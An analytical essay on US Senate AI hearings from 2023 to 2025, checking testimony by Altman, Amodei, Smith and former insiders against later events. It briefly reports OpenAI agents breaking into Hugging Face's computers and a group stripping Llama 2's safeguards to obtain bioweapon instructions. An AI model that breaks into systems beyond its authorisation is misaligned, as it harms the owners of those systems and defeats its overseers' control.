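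IBM disagreed that a new framework was necessary. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) argued that the common law, the rules judges have built up through past cases, could mostly handle the problem. She did not want Section 230's protection to extend to AI. She also asked for federal law to override state laws on similar subjects, and for enforcement by agencies "rather than through a private right of action", meaning lawsuits by individuals. But when Blumenthal suggested at the hearing that her idea of a duty of care fitted with a private right of action, she had answered, "Yes, that's exactly right." The transcript alone therefore gives the wrong impression of IBM's position on private lawsuits, one of Hawley's main proposals.

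### Blumenthal: who pays the artists?

Blumenthal asked how to make sure that AI systems respect, acknowledge and compensate the people whose work is used to train them. Altman wrote that OpenAI was in discussions with many creators and content owners. He gave examples of artists who use AI, including Paul McCartney and the science fiction writer Tim Boucher. He also wrote that models learn statistical patterns and are not designed to store or repeat what they are trained on. He addressed payment only by saying that OpenAI licensed some specialized content, as in its partnership with the image library Shutterstock, and expected to sign more such agreements.

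Boucher learned only much later that Altman had mentioned him to the Senate. He wrote on his website that OpenAI had not been in discussions with him, though he used its products at least a dozen times a day and would welcome an email. Altman had cited Boucher as someone experimenting with AI tools, not as someone OpenAI had consulted. But Boucher's use of OpenAI's products does not show that the company pays the people whose work trained them.

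Marcus's answer was specific enough to become a bill with few changes. Under his proposal, companies would have to get permission and buy a license before training on copyrighted work. After perhaps three years, systems that could not identify and pay their sources would lose all legal access to copyrighted material. The plan would probably shut down most current chatbots if Congress adopted it.

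### Counting the answers

| Senator | Question | Altman's answer | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | What should Congress consider? | Existing laws, voluntary commitments, licensing for future models | Restatement |
| Kennedy | Which dangerous-capability tests do you use? | The GPT-4 system card | Restatement |
| Kennedy | Which tests must a model pass? | No list; two review routes and a safety board | New fact |
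| Tillis | What threatens creators, and what will you do? | Creators disagree; talks continue | No answer |
| Tillis | What records of training data do you keep? | Records exist; main sources already disclosed | Restatement, with a new detail |
| Tillis | Will creators get control? | Opt-outs and further ideas; nothing on works already used | No answer |
| Durbin | How will you protect children? | Current policies | Restatement |
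| Durbin | Which regulations do you support? | The same text that Kennedy received | Restatement |
| Durbin | What should a liability framework contain? | Shared responsibility, divided by who took precautions and who broke the rules | New, but only as a policy position |
| Blumenthal | How should creators get credit and payment? | Talks, examples of artists, some licensing | Restatement |

Of the ten responses, six were mainly restatements, two did not answer the question, one gave a new fact and one gave a new policy position. None was mainly a promise, but several contained promises, such as an intention to share more about how OpenAI decides on releases. Altman gave no dates for these promises. A stricter reader could also count the response to Blumenthal's question as not answering it, but this would not change the number of new facts.

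Four of the ten questions asked for information that only OpenAI had: Kennedy's second and third, and Tillis's second and third. The answers to those four contained the only two facts about OpenAI that were probably new and useful, the safety board and the existence of training records. The other six questions asked mostly for opinions or general policy. Senators can get opinions elsewhere, and a company asked for its views has little reason to volunteer facts.

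### Microsoft's answers to narrower questions

There are no written answers from Anthropic for comparison. The Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record of the July 2023 hearing with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contains no written questions to any witness. Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia did receive written questions after the hearing on 12 September 2023.

Smith (2023), the written answers of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, covers seven questions, mostly about China and children. Four asked for a number. Asked how often people in China had accessed a Microsoft database of celebrity faces, Smith said the company had retired the database in 2019 and had no data on where its users were. Asked how much Microsoft had invested in AI development in China, he said it tracked AI spending by business unit, not by region. Asked how many of its employees in China belonged to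 the Communist Party, he said it didn't ask them. The fourth question was how often the Chinese government had requested user data. Smith said Microsoft had received 25 legal requests from Chinese law enforcement in 2021 and 2022 and had rejected them all. Microsoft had already published the number of requests in a transparency report.

Microsoft gave only one number in reply to the four precise questions, and it was not new. They were still better questions than "How should we make sure AI systems respect artists?", because readers can see that three numbers are missing and read the company's reasons. The most informative reply came when a senator asked whether employees in China had ever accessed Americans' personal data. Smith never answered yes or no, but he wrote that engineers outside the United States had no standing access to data from Microsoft's Bing chatbot that was linked to people's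 names. They could get access to chats with the account details removed when their work required it. A senator could have followed up on this, since people often put names and personal details in the chats themselves.

Broad questions drew less useful answers. Hawley asked William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, how an invasion of Taiwan would affect the company's supply chains. Dally (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, replied in one sentence that Nvidia would need to find alternative sources for a wide range of components and services. He also gave one-sentence answers to Hawley's two other questions, which asked for policy recommendations.

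### What a written question can do

A witness cannot use up a senator's time when answering in writing, and Kennedy could not have gone through the GPT-4 system card page by page in his seven minutes. The answers go to the committee, and the law against false statements covers documents, so a company has good reason to check its answers before signing them. OpenAI can remove the system card from its website, but the Senate Judiciary Committee reproduced all 60 pages in its printed record. An answer that only restates earlier claims still records what the company claimed on a given date.

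The company also has time to prepare. IBM replied on 5 June, Marcus on 13 June and OpenAI on 22 June. Altman's answers read as though several careful people had reviewed them, and the duplicated text suggests that the reviewers were working from approved language. Written answers also avoid the pressure that sometimes leads witnesses to say more than they intended, as Altman did when Graham asked him about drones.

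The biggest problem was the lack of a follow-up. After Altman disclosed the safety board, the obvious next question was whether it had ever blocked a release, but the printed record contains only one round of answers. A senator could have sent Altman a letter, which he could have ignored, or waited for his next appearance before Congress, almost two years later. Committees could partly fix this with little effort by sending a second round of questions whenever an answer is incomplete.

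Publication is also slow. The May 2023 record was printed in 2024, and the record with Microsoft's answers came out in 2025. Blumenthal had said at the September hearing that he hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023, before either record was published. The Senate Judiciary Committee also posts some answers on its website as separate files, as it did for its July 2023 hearing, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, so readers can see those without waiting for the printed volume. But the plain-text edition of the May record omits the appendix, so searching it for "safety board" will not find Altman's answer to Kennedy.

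## Later testimony by AI executives, and whether the 2023 answers held up

On 25 July 2023, ten weeks after Altman testified, the same subcommittee questioned Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021. Two computer scientists testified with him: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. All three took an oath. Only four senators spoke, compared with thirteen in May, according to the lightly edited *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), so Blumenthal and Hawley each had several turns and could return to a subject.

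### Amodei's forecast about biological weapons

Amodei said Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. He said some steps in making a biological weapon depend on specialist knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks, and that this helps keep the public safe. The AI tools of the day could supply some of those steps, he said, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this trend, he saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems would fill in all the missing pieces and let many more people carry out large-scale attacks. When Hawley later asked each witness what Congress should do first, Amodei said the danger would come in 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024.

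Amodei disclosed the study a day before Anthropic published its own account, but he did not say which steps the models had supplied, how often they got them right, or how much they added to what a trained biologist already knows. He said the government officials Anthropic had briefed all found the results disquieting. No senator asked who they were, although a committee could have called them to check his account.

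Blumenthal returned to the study, contrasting Anthropic's use of biosecurity experts with a company that he said had used graduate students for the same job. He asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise. He added that a test can look reliable and later turn out to miss things, so regulators should be able to replace tests as they learn.

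Amodei's forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with a new product that July. Amodei was roughly right about when the companies would start treating the danger as present. His stronger claim, that AI would supply every missing piece, remains unproven, and no large-scale biological attack using AI is publicly known.

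Amodei wanted new models to pass safety tests before any public release, with outside experts and government national security specialists taking part in the testing. He accepted the term "prior restraint" for this and did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran it. Bengio went further and asked for licenses. Russell proposed forcing companies to withdraw systems that broke certain rules. He argued that companies would have a strong reason to find out how their products worked if they could not sell them again until they proved the violation would never recur. He also wanted a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, and members of Congress asked about it by letter.

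Hawley was more interested in who owned Anthropic. Amodei confirmed that Google had invested but had no board seat, and guessed that its share was in the "low double digits". Court papers made public in 2025 put it at 14%, so this answer held up. Hawley also read out press reports that contractors in Kenya had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour screening violent and sexual text for OpenAI. Amodei replied that more than 75% of the workers at Anthropic's contractors were in the United States and Canada and that all earned more than California's minimum wage. He said he would have to discuss exact numbers with Hawley directly, and the printed record contains none.

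Amodei told Hawley that Anthropic did not train on publicly available information. That answer cannot be right as transcribed, because the company's documentation for Claude 2 listed public web pages among its training data. He was talking about privacy, so he may have meant personal information, or the transcript may have lost a word. Nobody questioned the answer at the time.

### The September 2023 hearing and the closed forums

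On 12 September 2023 the subcommittee heard Brad Smith of Microsoft, William Dally of Nvidia, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Blumenthal and Hawley had just published an outline for legislation that included licensing by an independent body. Smith supported licensing for the most capable models, as Microsoft had in a policy paper that May. Dally was more skeptical and called uncontrollable general intelligence science fiction.

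The next day Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, opened the first of nine AI Insight Forums. He had invited Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and about twenty others, including union leaders and civil rights advocates. The press could not attend. More than 60 senators came, but they listened while Schumer and a few colleagues ran the discussion. Schumer told reporters afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, a question that did not commit them to any specific policy.

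Schumer argued that people speak more frankly in private, and they may have, but the public had to rely on what participants chose to repeat outside. According to press accounts, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, said his colleagues had spent $800 to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 model and then obtained instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that people could find such instructions online. In an open hearing, a senator could have asked Zuckerberg whether Meta had tested for this before release, and his answer would be on the record. No committee ran the forums, so the law against false statements probably did not cover what the executives said there.

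In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a policy roadmap based on the forums. They urged at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research and left regulation to the committees. They did not propose the licensing agency that Altman had endorsed under oath a year earlier.

### Altman before the Commerce Committee

When Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, Republicans controlled the Senate and Ted Cruz of Texas chaired the Commerce Committee. Cruz wanted to examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up American AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). Altman appeared with Smith, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Twenty-two senators spoke, most for about five minutes. The official record, the Senate Commerce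 Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), shows no oath before the opening statements. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the audience as largely friendly and deferential.

Much of the session was about electricity, permits and export controls. Altman wanted more power plants, more chip factories and easier entry for foreign researchers. His written statement contained no request for regulation, although his 2023 statement had included one.

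Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked a friendly question about how to protect children, and Altman said OpenAI would apply tighter rules to them "if we knew for sure when a user was a child". His 2023 answer to Durbin about OpenAI's age limits was therefore incomplete, because he had not said that the company could not reliably tell who was under 18. Altman then volunteered that people had begun relying on AI for emotional support. He said this was new "in recent months" and needed careful watching.

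Altman also told Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, that OpenAI would release an open model, which others could download and build on, that summer. The company released two in August. This was one of his few promises to Congress that included a date and a result anyone could check.

Nine senators sent Altman more than 45 written questions afterwards, compared with ten after the 2023 hearing. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked how many gigawatt-hours of electricity OpenAI had used to train its GPT-4.1 model. Altman replied with two paragraphs about efficiency but gave no figure. Asked about diesel generators, he said OpenAI was not using any. Markey also asked what the company was doing about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make up. Altman answered that it had usage policies, which tell customers what they may do but do not affect the model's accuracy.

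### Licensing

Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America adopted a "heavy handed prior approval" process like the European Union's. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. The question was loaded, since the EU's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get approval before release. No witness corrected Cruz when he also said that opponents had "overwhelmingly defeated" California's safety bill, SB 1047, which the legislature had passed and the governor had vetoed.

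Even so, Altman had changed his position. The licensing agency he proposed in 2023 would have run a prior approval process. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) compared his new answer with the old one and noted that a different party was now in power. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the executives' testimony a notable shift for some of them.

Altman explained himself only when Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough for now. He said that it wasn't and that some policy was good, but that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". When answering Cruz, he had mainly warned about limits on training data, obstacles to building infrastructure, and standards set too early. None of these concerns is an argument against testing a dangerous model before release. One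 guess in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* was that Altman was just representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

Altman's earlier reasoning makes his change of position on licensing harder to defend. In 2023 he told Hirono that licensing was meant for when artificial general intelligence was approaching, not for the models of the day. In his 2025 statement, he predicted that OpenAI would reach it during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. By his 2023 reasoning, the case for licensing had become stronger.

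Smith also shifted, from backing licensing in 2023 to agreeing with Altman in 2025 and warning against preapproval requirements, including in the states. In the last minutes of the 2025 hearing, however, he listed "pre-release reviews" among the things the federal government should lead on, and nobody asked him how they would differ from preapproval.

In September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. Such requirements need not include licensing, because a law can make a company run certain tests and fine it for skipping them without requiring official approval for a release. Over 40 months, OpenAI had endorsed licensing, warned against prior approval, and then asked for binding rules. Altman's 2023 answer was an opinion about policy, so it was not false, but he had abandoned it by 2025. Schatz came closest to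 following up, but he began by saying that nobody on his side wanted European-style preapproval, so nobody in that exchange defended the 2023 proposal.

### Equity

When Kennedy asked Altman in 2023 whether he made a lot of money, Altman replied that he had no equity in OpenAI. In a December 2024 interview, Altman said he had a tiny stake, insignificant to him, through an old fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he had led until 2019. He said he had also held a stake through a fund of the venture capital firm Sequoia but had sold it. Given the age of the Y Combinator fund, he very likely had that stake when he testified.

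Altman's answer was therefore incomplete, and read literally it was probably wrong. It was right in that he did not hold a large founder's stake, which is what most people would have had in mind. He had also been the legal owner of OpenAI's venture fund. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and gave him no financial interest, and it removed him as owner in 2024.

Kennedy's question was probably too narrow. Altman has invested heavily in other companies, some of which could do business with OpenAI. The largest known example is Helion, a fusion power company in which he invested $375 million. In his opening remarks at the 2025 hearing, he mentioned Helion as a company he had worked on. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, later asked in writing what OpenAI, not Altman himself, was investing in energy sources such as fusion, and he listed no investments. When she also asked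 how government could help fusion grow, he mentioned early explorations with "a range of fission and fusion companies" but named none. A senator who wanted to know how Altman might profit from OpenAI's decisions would have to ask for a list of his holdings in its suppliers and customers.

### Section 230

Altman told Graham that he did not think OpenAI was claiming Section 230 protection. Three weeks later, Georgia radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won the case in May 2025 without relying on Section 230.

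OpenAI raised Section 230 in November 2025 as one of its defenses to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Altman's 2023 answer to Senator Graham, that OpenAI was not claiming the law's protection, seems to have been true when he gave it but was no longer true after this filing. Defense lawyers ordinarily plead every argument they might need, since a court may refuse to hear one that they raise late. A chief executive's statement that his company is not claiming a protection is therefore almost no guide to what it will do when someone sues. Graham would have learned more by asking whether OpenAI would give up the defense.

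Section 230 is one of the few subjects on which the 2023 testimony had a direct result. According to Hendrix's record, Blumenthal said in July 2023 that what witnesses had told him and Hawley had led them to introduce a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 protection.

### Advertising, user profiles and time spent

When Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever run ads, Altman refused to rule it out. Though less satisfying than some of his other answers at the time, it proved to be one of his more honest ones. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said the revenue would help more people use the product with fewer limits, and that advertisers would not influence answers or see conversations.

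Altman gave Durbin a firmer statement in June 2023, writing that OpenAI did not sell ads, build profiles of users, or try to maximize the time they spent on its products. He described the company's practices at the time and did not promise to keep them, and the part about ads is now out of date. The part about profiles has held up almost as poorly. ChatGPT can now draw on a user's past conversations, and Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that AI systems are most useful when they become "very personalized to you". He urged Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, to treat the privacy of such systems as one of the most important AI issues of the coming years. OpenAI could reply that a memory kept for the user's benefit is different from a profile sold to advertisers, but users would have to rely on the company to distinguish between the two.

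OpenAI still says that it does not optimize ChatGPT for time spent. But in September 2025 it launched Sora, a social app built around a scrolling feed of AI-generated videos, which suggests that the company has some interest in holding people's attention. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify its claim about ChatGPT without its data. A senator could ask how many minutes per day users spent on ChatGPT, on average, in each year since 2023, and whether any employee's bonus depends on that number.

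### Persuasion, the profit cap and the safety board

In 2023, Altman told Ossoff that persuasion was one of the abilities that should make a model subject to licensing. In the 2025 written questions, Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, asked Altman whether the government should ban superhuman persuasion by AI and what OpenAI was doing to prevent it. Altman's reply did not mention persuasion. He wrote that OpenAI's models have no agenda and that an AI assistant ought to "assist humanity, not to shape it". Three weeks before the hearing, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the dangerous abilities it tracks under its safety framework, saying it would handle the problem through its usage rules and other policies. Wicker did not ask about this change.

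Of the senators, Schatz most clearly went back to the earlier testimony. He reminded Altman of telling the Senate in 2023 how OpenAI's structure kept it true to its charitable mission. One safeguard was a cap on investors' profits, with anything above it going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI now planned to remove the cap, and Schatz asked whether it still intended to use the excess profits to support workers who lost their jobs to AI. Altman answered that the nonprofit would stay in control and that the new structure would attract capital, but he did not say what would happen to the workers.

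Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, asked at the hearing why OpenAI had decided that week to keep the nonprofit in charge. Altman replied that the company had "never planned to have the nonprofit convert into anything", and she moved on to a question for Su about supply chains. His reply was literally accurate, since the plan OpenAI published in December 2024 would have kept the nonprofit in existence. But the nonprofit would have lost control of the business, which was what critics objected to.

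Schatz also asked whether the board's core duties included making sure models were thoroughly tested before release. Altman described a Safety and Security Committee, formed in 2024, which hears from management about safety evaluations and "exercises oversight over major model releases". In 2023 he had told Kennedy about a safety board that reviewed new models. He has not told either senator whether these bodies ever stopped or delayed a release.

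### Returning to the record

Amy Klobuchar was the only senator who attended both of Altman's hearings, according to Senate Judiciary and Commerce Committee attendance lists. Blumenthal and Hawley, who had the most reason to ask him what had become of the licensing agency he proposed, do not sit on the Commerce Committee. At the 2023 hearing, Klobuchar had presented a polling address that ChatGPT made up. In 2025 she asked Altman what measures OpenAI uses to judge whether its models' answers are correct. He said that hallucinations were "getting much better" but named no measure. She said that senators would be watching, and moved on to deepfakes.

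Within days of the 2025 hearing, several journalists had compared Altman's two statements on licensing, which they could do because the first was public and in his own words. A sworn record therefore has some value even if no senator looks at it again, because it stops a company from denying what it once said. But reporters cannot make Altman explain the difference. He could have said at the 2025 hearing that he had been wrong in 2023, and nobody who questioned him about licensing there asked him to.

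Committee staff could improve the questioning with little effort by giving each senator a page of the witness's earlier answers, with a note of what has happened since. One of Schatz's written questions shows what this can produce. He asked separately whether OpenAI maintained its 2023 voluntary commitments to the Biden White House and those it made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Altman wrote that OpenAI "remains committed to fulfilling" the Seoul commitments. On the White House commitments, he wrote only that the company continued to prioritize safe, secure and transparent AI.

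## Former employees and a former board member before the Senate, September 2024

On 17 September 2024, Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee questioned people who had left AI companies. Hawley said the executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest in what they're saying", and that the subcommittee would now start to test their promises. The hearing was the last of six the subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, counted 21 witnesses across the six, most of them from the technology industry.

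The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), the official page for the hearing, lists four witnesses. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, had sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023, when she and three other directors removed Altman, who returned within days. William Saunders had worked at OpenAI for three years on techniques for controlling advanced AI and resigned in February 2024. Margaret Mitchell had started Google's Ethical AI team and now worked at Hugging Face, which hosts models for others to download. David Evan Harris had worked at Facebook, later Meta, from 2018 to 2023. All four took an oath, and seven senators asked questions, according to the transcript Hendrix published.

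### Saunders on OpenAI

Saunders made the hearing's most serious factual claim, writing in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The claim seems to have been new, though The New York Times had reported in July that an outside hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and read staff discussions.

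Saunders gave no dates for the weaknesses and did not say whether OpenAI had fixed them. No senator asked him for these details, although a committee could have checked them against the company's security records.

Saunders also said that OpenAI's new model, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had published this finding itself five days earlier in o1's system card, where it rated the risk "medium". The company argued there that such experts already know a great deal, and that the model could not replace the laboratory skills a novice lacks. Saunders did not mention the point about laboratory skills. He had resigned seven months before the release, so he knew no more on this subject than a careful reader of the system card.

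The same is true of his statement that o1 had gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to winning a gold medal. According to OpenAI's published results, a version specially trained for programming passed the gold threshold only when it could submit 10,000 answers per problem. Under the competition's limit of 50, it finished around the middle of the field.

Saunders said artificial general intelligence (AGI) could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. When Blumenthal invited predictions at the end of the hearing, Saunders put the chance of something that could be catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10% or more, and said it would probably take longer. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* reported the three years but not the 10%, which made him sound more certain than he was.

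The three years he gave run until September 2027, but some of the dangers he described came sooner. He told Blumenthal that OpenAI was not ready for models that could help novices make biological weapons. Ten months later, the company put extra safeguards on a product because it could not rule out that the product could do this. He also warned of AI systems that conduct cyberattacks on their own, 22 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

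### Toner on the board's view

In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), Toner wrote that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, acknowledging limits on what she could discuss. She cited two incidents that the press had already reported.

The first concerned the deployment safety board, set up to coordinate safety between OpenAI and Microsoft. Toner said that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the safety board's approval. The New York Times had reported this in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied it, then acknowledged that it had run a small test of an early version before the safety board reviewed it.

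This is probably the same safety board that Altman described to Kennedy in his written answers of June 2023, several months after the test in India. He explained which models went to the board but did not mention that a partner had bypassed it. Kennedy had asked which tests a model must pass, so the omission did not make Altman's answer false. The most important fact about the board, that it had failed in one of its first cases, came out only through a former director and a newspaper.

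Toner's other example was GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, the day before a Google event. She said people inside the company had raised concerns that it could not fully meet its safety commitments before the launch. OpenAI had already told the Washington Post that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Hawley then read her part of Altman's 2023 testimony, including the claim that outside experts conduct "detailed reviews and independent audits" before any release, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said the company's activities could accurately be described that way, but the important questions were how much was enough, who decided, and under what incentives. A safety team, she said, might help design a product from the start, or receive it a couple of weeks before launch and do what it could.

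This was the most direct test of an executive's sworn statement in the series. Hawley had read out several claims at once, and Toner answered them all together. He might have got a clearer answer by asking about the audits alone. Instead he asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. Toner replied that she had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions about its own progress were right, and was somewhat less concerned if they were wrong.

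### Mitchell and Harris on Google and Meta

Mitchell wrote in her *Written Testimony* (2024) that promotions and raises at Google pushed employees to launch as much as possible. A researcher who prevents a disaster has nothing to show for it, because nobody can prove the disaster would have happened. Mitchell got around this by turning safety work into something employees could launch. She and her colleagues created model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Companies across the industry now publish them.

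She also doubted Google's claim that its language model PaLM had learned to translate between Bengali and English without training on paired sentences in the two languages. She argued that developers rarely know in detail what is in their training data. She had left Google before it released PaLM, so her doubt came from general expertise rather than inside knowledge of the model.

Harris wrote in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024) that the two Meta teams he had worked on, Civic Integrity and Responsible AI, no longer existed. He told senators that at least two of the biggest technology companies used a joke about running from a bear to explain how much to spend on safety. The bear, which represents regulators, catches only the slowest runner, so a company needs to do only slightly better than the worst one. He also said he had watched lobbyists in California get legislators to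 replace "shall" with "may" at the last minute, which turned requirements into suggestions.

Stanford researchers had found images of child sexual abuse in a data set that developers used to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5. Harris said that Runway, one of the companies behind that model, had removed its copy from Hugging Face after he contacted it, but that Hugging Face still hosted other versions. Mitchell, who worked at Hugging Face but was testifying in a personal capacity, said she had not known this and wanted to follow up with him.

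### Sorting the claims

The first table lists the witnesses' main factual claims about companies. The second lists their opinions and forecasts, which even a truthful witness under oath can get wrong.

| Witness | Factual claim | New at the hearing? | Confirmed or disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | Hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Apparently yes | No known document settles it |
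| Saunders | o1 can help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat | No | OpenAI's own finding |
| Saunders | OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its leaders after struggling for resources, and no longer exists | No | OpenAI had confirmed in May 2024 that it had dissolved the team |
| Saunders | Departing OpenAI staff had to sign non-disparagement agreements or lose their equity | No | OpenAI had admitted to the terms and dropped them |
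| Saunders | OpenAI set release dates with customers first, then fitted in safety work | Partly | OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o |
| Toner | Microsoft released GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval | No | Microsoft denied it, then acknowledged a test |
| Toner | Staff worried that the GPT-4o launch had squeezed safety work | No | OpenAI denied cutting corners |
| Mitchell | Google's promotions rewarded launches over foresight | No, a common complaint | She gave no figures |
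| Harris | Meta no longer has the two safety teams he worked on | No | Meta had said it moved the staff to other teams |
| Harris | Hugging Face still hosted versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Only just public | Mitchell did not dispute it |

| Witness | Opinions and forecasts |
|---|---|
| Saunders | AGI is plausible within three years, and OpenAI will probably not be ready for it |
| Toner | Human-level AI within a decade or two is a real possibility, and China is far from overtaking the United States |
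| Mitchell | AGI may be the wrong goal, and systems built for specific tasks are easier to control |
| Harris | Voluntary self-regulation does not work, and it is not too late to regulate |

Only one of the ten factual claims was clearly both important and new. Altman's written answers of 2023 contained about as many new facts, but the insiders also testified under oath to several things that companies had denied or played down in the press.

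### What former insiders can tell a committee

People who did the testing can tell senators what happens when tests are unfinished and the launch date is near, which an executive can leave out while truthfully saying that his company tests its models extensively. Saunders testified that OpenAI would promise customers a date, and that the amount of safety work then depended on the time left and on office politics. Toner wrote that launch dates determined safety work at some companies, and asked senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way. Mitchell said that companies usually leave responsible-AI staff out of critical decisions. Harris recalled an acquaintance who avoided teams like his because the work gave people nothing to put in a performance review.

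These accounts show much the same pattern at three companies. The witnesses' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Toner said she was drawing partly on press reports and on what she had heard around the industry. But an account of incentives is easier to check than a general assurance. A committee could compare when OpenAI set the GPT-4o launch date with when its safety tests began and ended, and could ask for the safety board's minutes on India. Insiders may be most useful for telling senators which records exist, but nobody at the hearing asked for any records.

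None of the four witnesses brought internal documents. Saunders attached an open letter, and Harris attached press articles and quotations from chief executives who favored regulation. By contrast, Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who testified to a Senate Commerce subcommittee in October 2021, had copied thousands of pages before she left, so senators could question Facebook about its own research.

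### Confidentiality, old knowledge and strong opinions

Toner had seen OpenAI from the most senior position but revealed the least new information, because she would say only what she could "without breaching any confidentiality obligations". She had said publicly that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. When Hawley asked her to elaborate, she returned to the safety board and the India test. A subpoena would probably have helped, since it is much harder for a company to sue a former director for obeying a committee's order than for volunteering information. The committee could also have interviewed her privately beforehand to settle which subjects she could discuss.

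Insiders' knowledge also goes out of date. Saunders had left seven months before the hearing, Toner ten months before, and Mitchell three and a half years before. OpenAI may have fixed its security weaknesses after Saunders left, without his knowing. He told senators that OpenAI would say it was improving, but that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

Blumenthal oversimplified when he said all four had left their companies over safety concerns. Toner lost her seat in the deal that brought Altman back, after she had voted to remove him. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021 while she was publicly protesting its treatment of Timnit Gebru, her co-lead on the Ethical AI team. Google said Mitchell had moved files outside the company. These facts don't make their testimony wrong, but a company's lawyer would raise them, and senators who wanted the public to believe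 the witnesses should have raised them first.

Hawley was right that the witnesses had less money at stake than the executives, but they had causes to promote. Harris had helped write two California bills on election deepfakes, and Saunders had signed the open letter he attached. All four favored regulation, and the subcommittee called nobody who had left a frontier developer believing the company was careful. Durbin told Harris "I was hoping you would say that" when Harris praised the outline for legislation that Blumenthal and Hawley had written.

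Leach criticizes the whole series for letting speculation about future benefits push aside present harms, such as scams and environmental damage. Toner and Saunders also spent most of their opening statements on a future technology, but they discussed its dangers. Mitchell and Harris concentrated on training data, deepfakes and abuse images. Harris said he had found almost no policy disagreements with other participants at conferences on human extinction.

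### OpenAI's response

OpenAI had no witness at the hearing, and TechTarget's report included no comment from the company. The day before, OpenAI had announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of the board with the power to delay a release. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI had set up the committee in May with 90 days to make recommendations, so the announcement was due in any case, though its timing suggests that the company wanted a safety measure to cite when the hearing took place.

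The new arrangement answered part of Toner's complaint, because the committee could now delay a launch rather than only advise. But its members were still OpenAI directors, and Toner had argued that a board can lose a fight with the chief executive and the investors. The arrangement did not address Saunders's request for outside testing with results that OpenAI would have to share. OpenAI had replied in June to the open letter that Saunders attached, saying that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

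### The remedies they asked for

Saunders asked for third-party tests before and after a model's release, and for a requirement to share the results. He also supported an independent oversight body like the one in the Blumenthal–Hawley outline. Under his approach, strict rules would apply only once tests showed that a model had a dangerous ability, so most developers would never face them. This approach relies on accurate tests, but Toner wrote that the science of measuring AI's abilities and risks was "extremely immature", and Saunders himself feared that OpenAI would miss dangerous abilities in future models.

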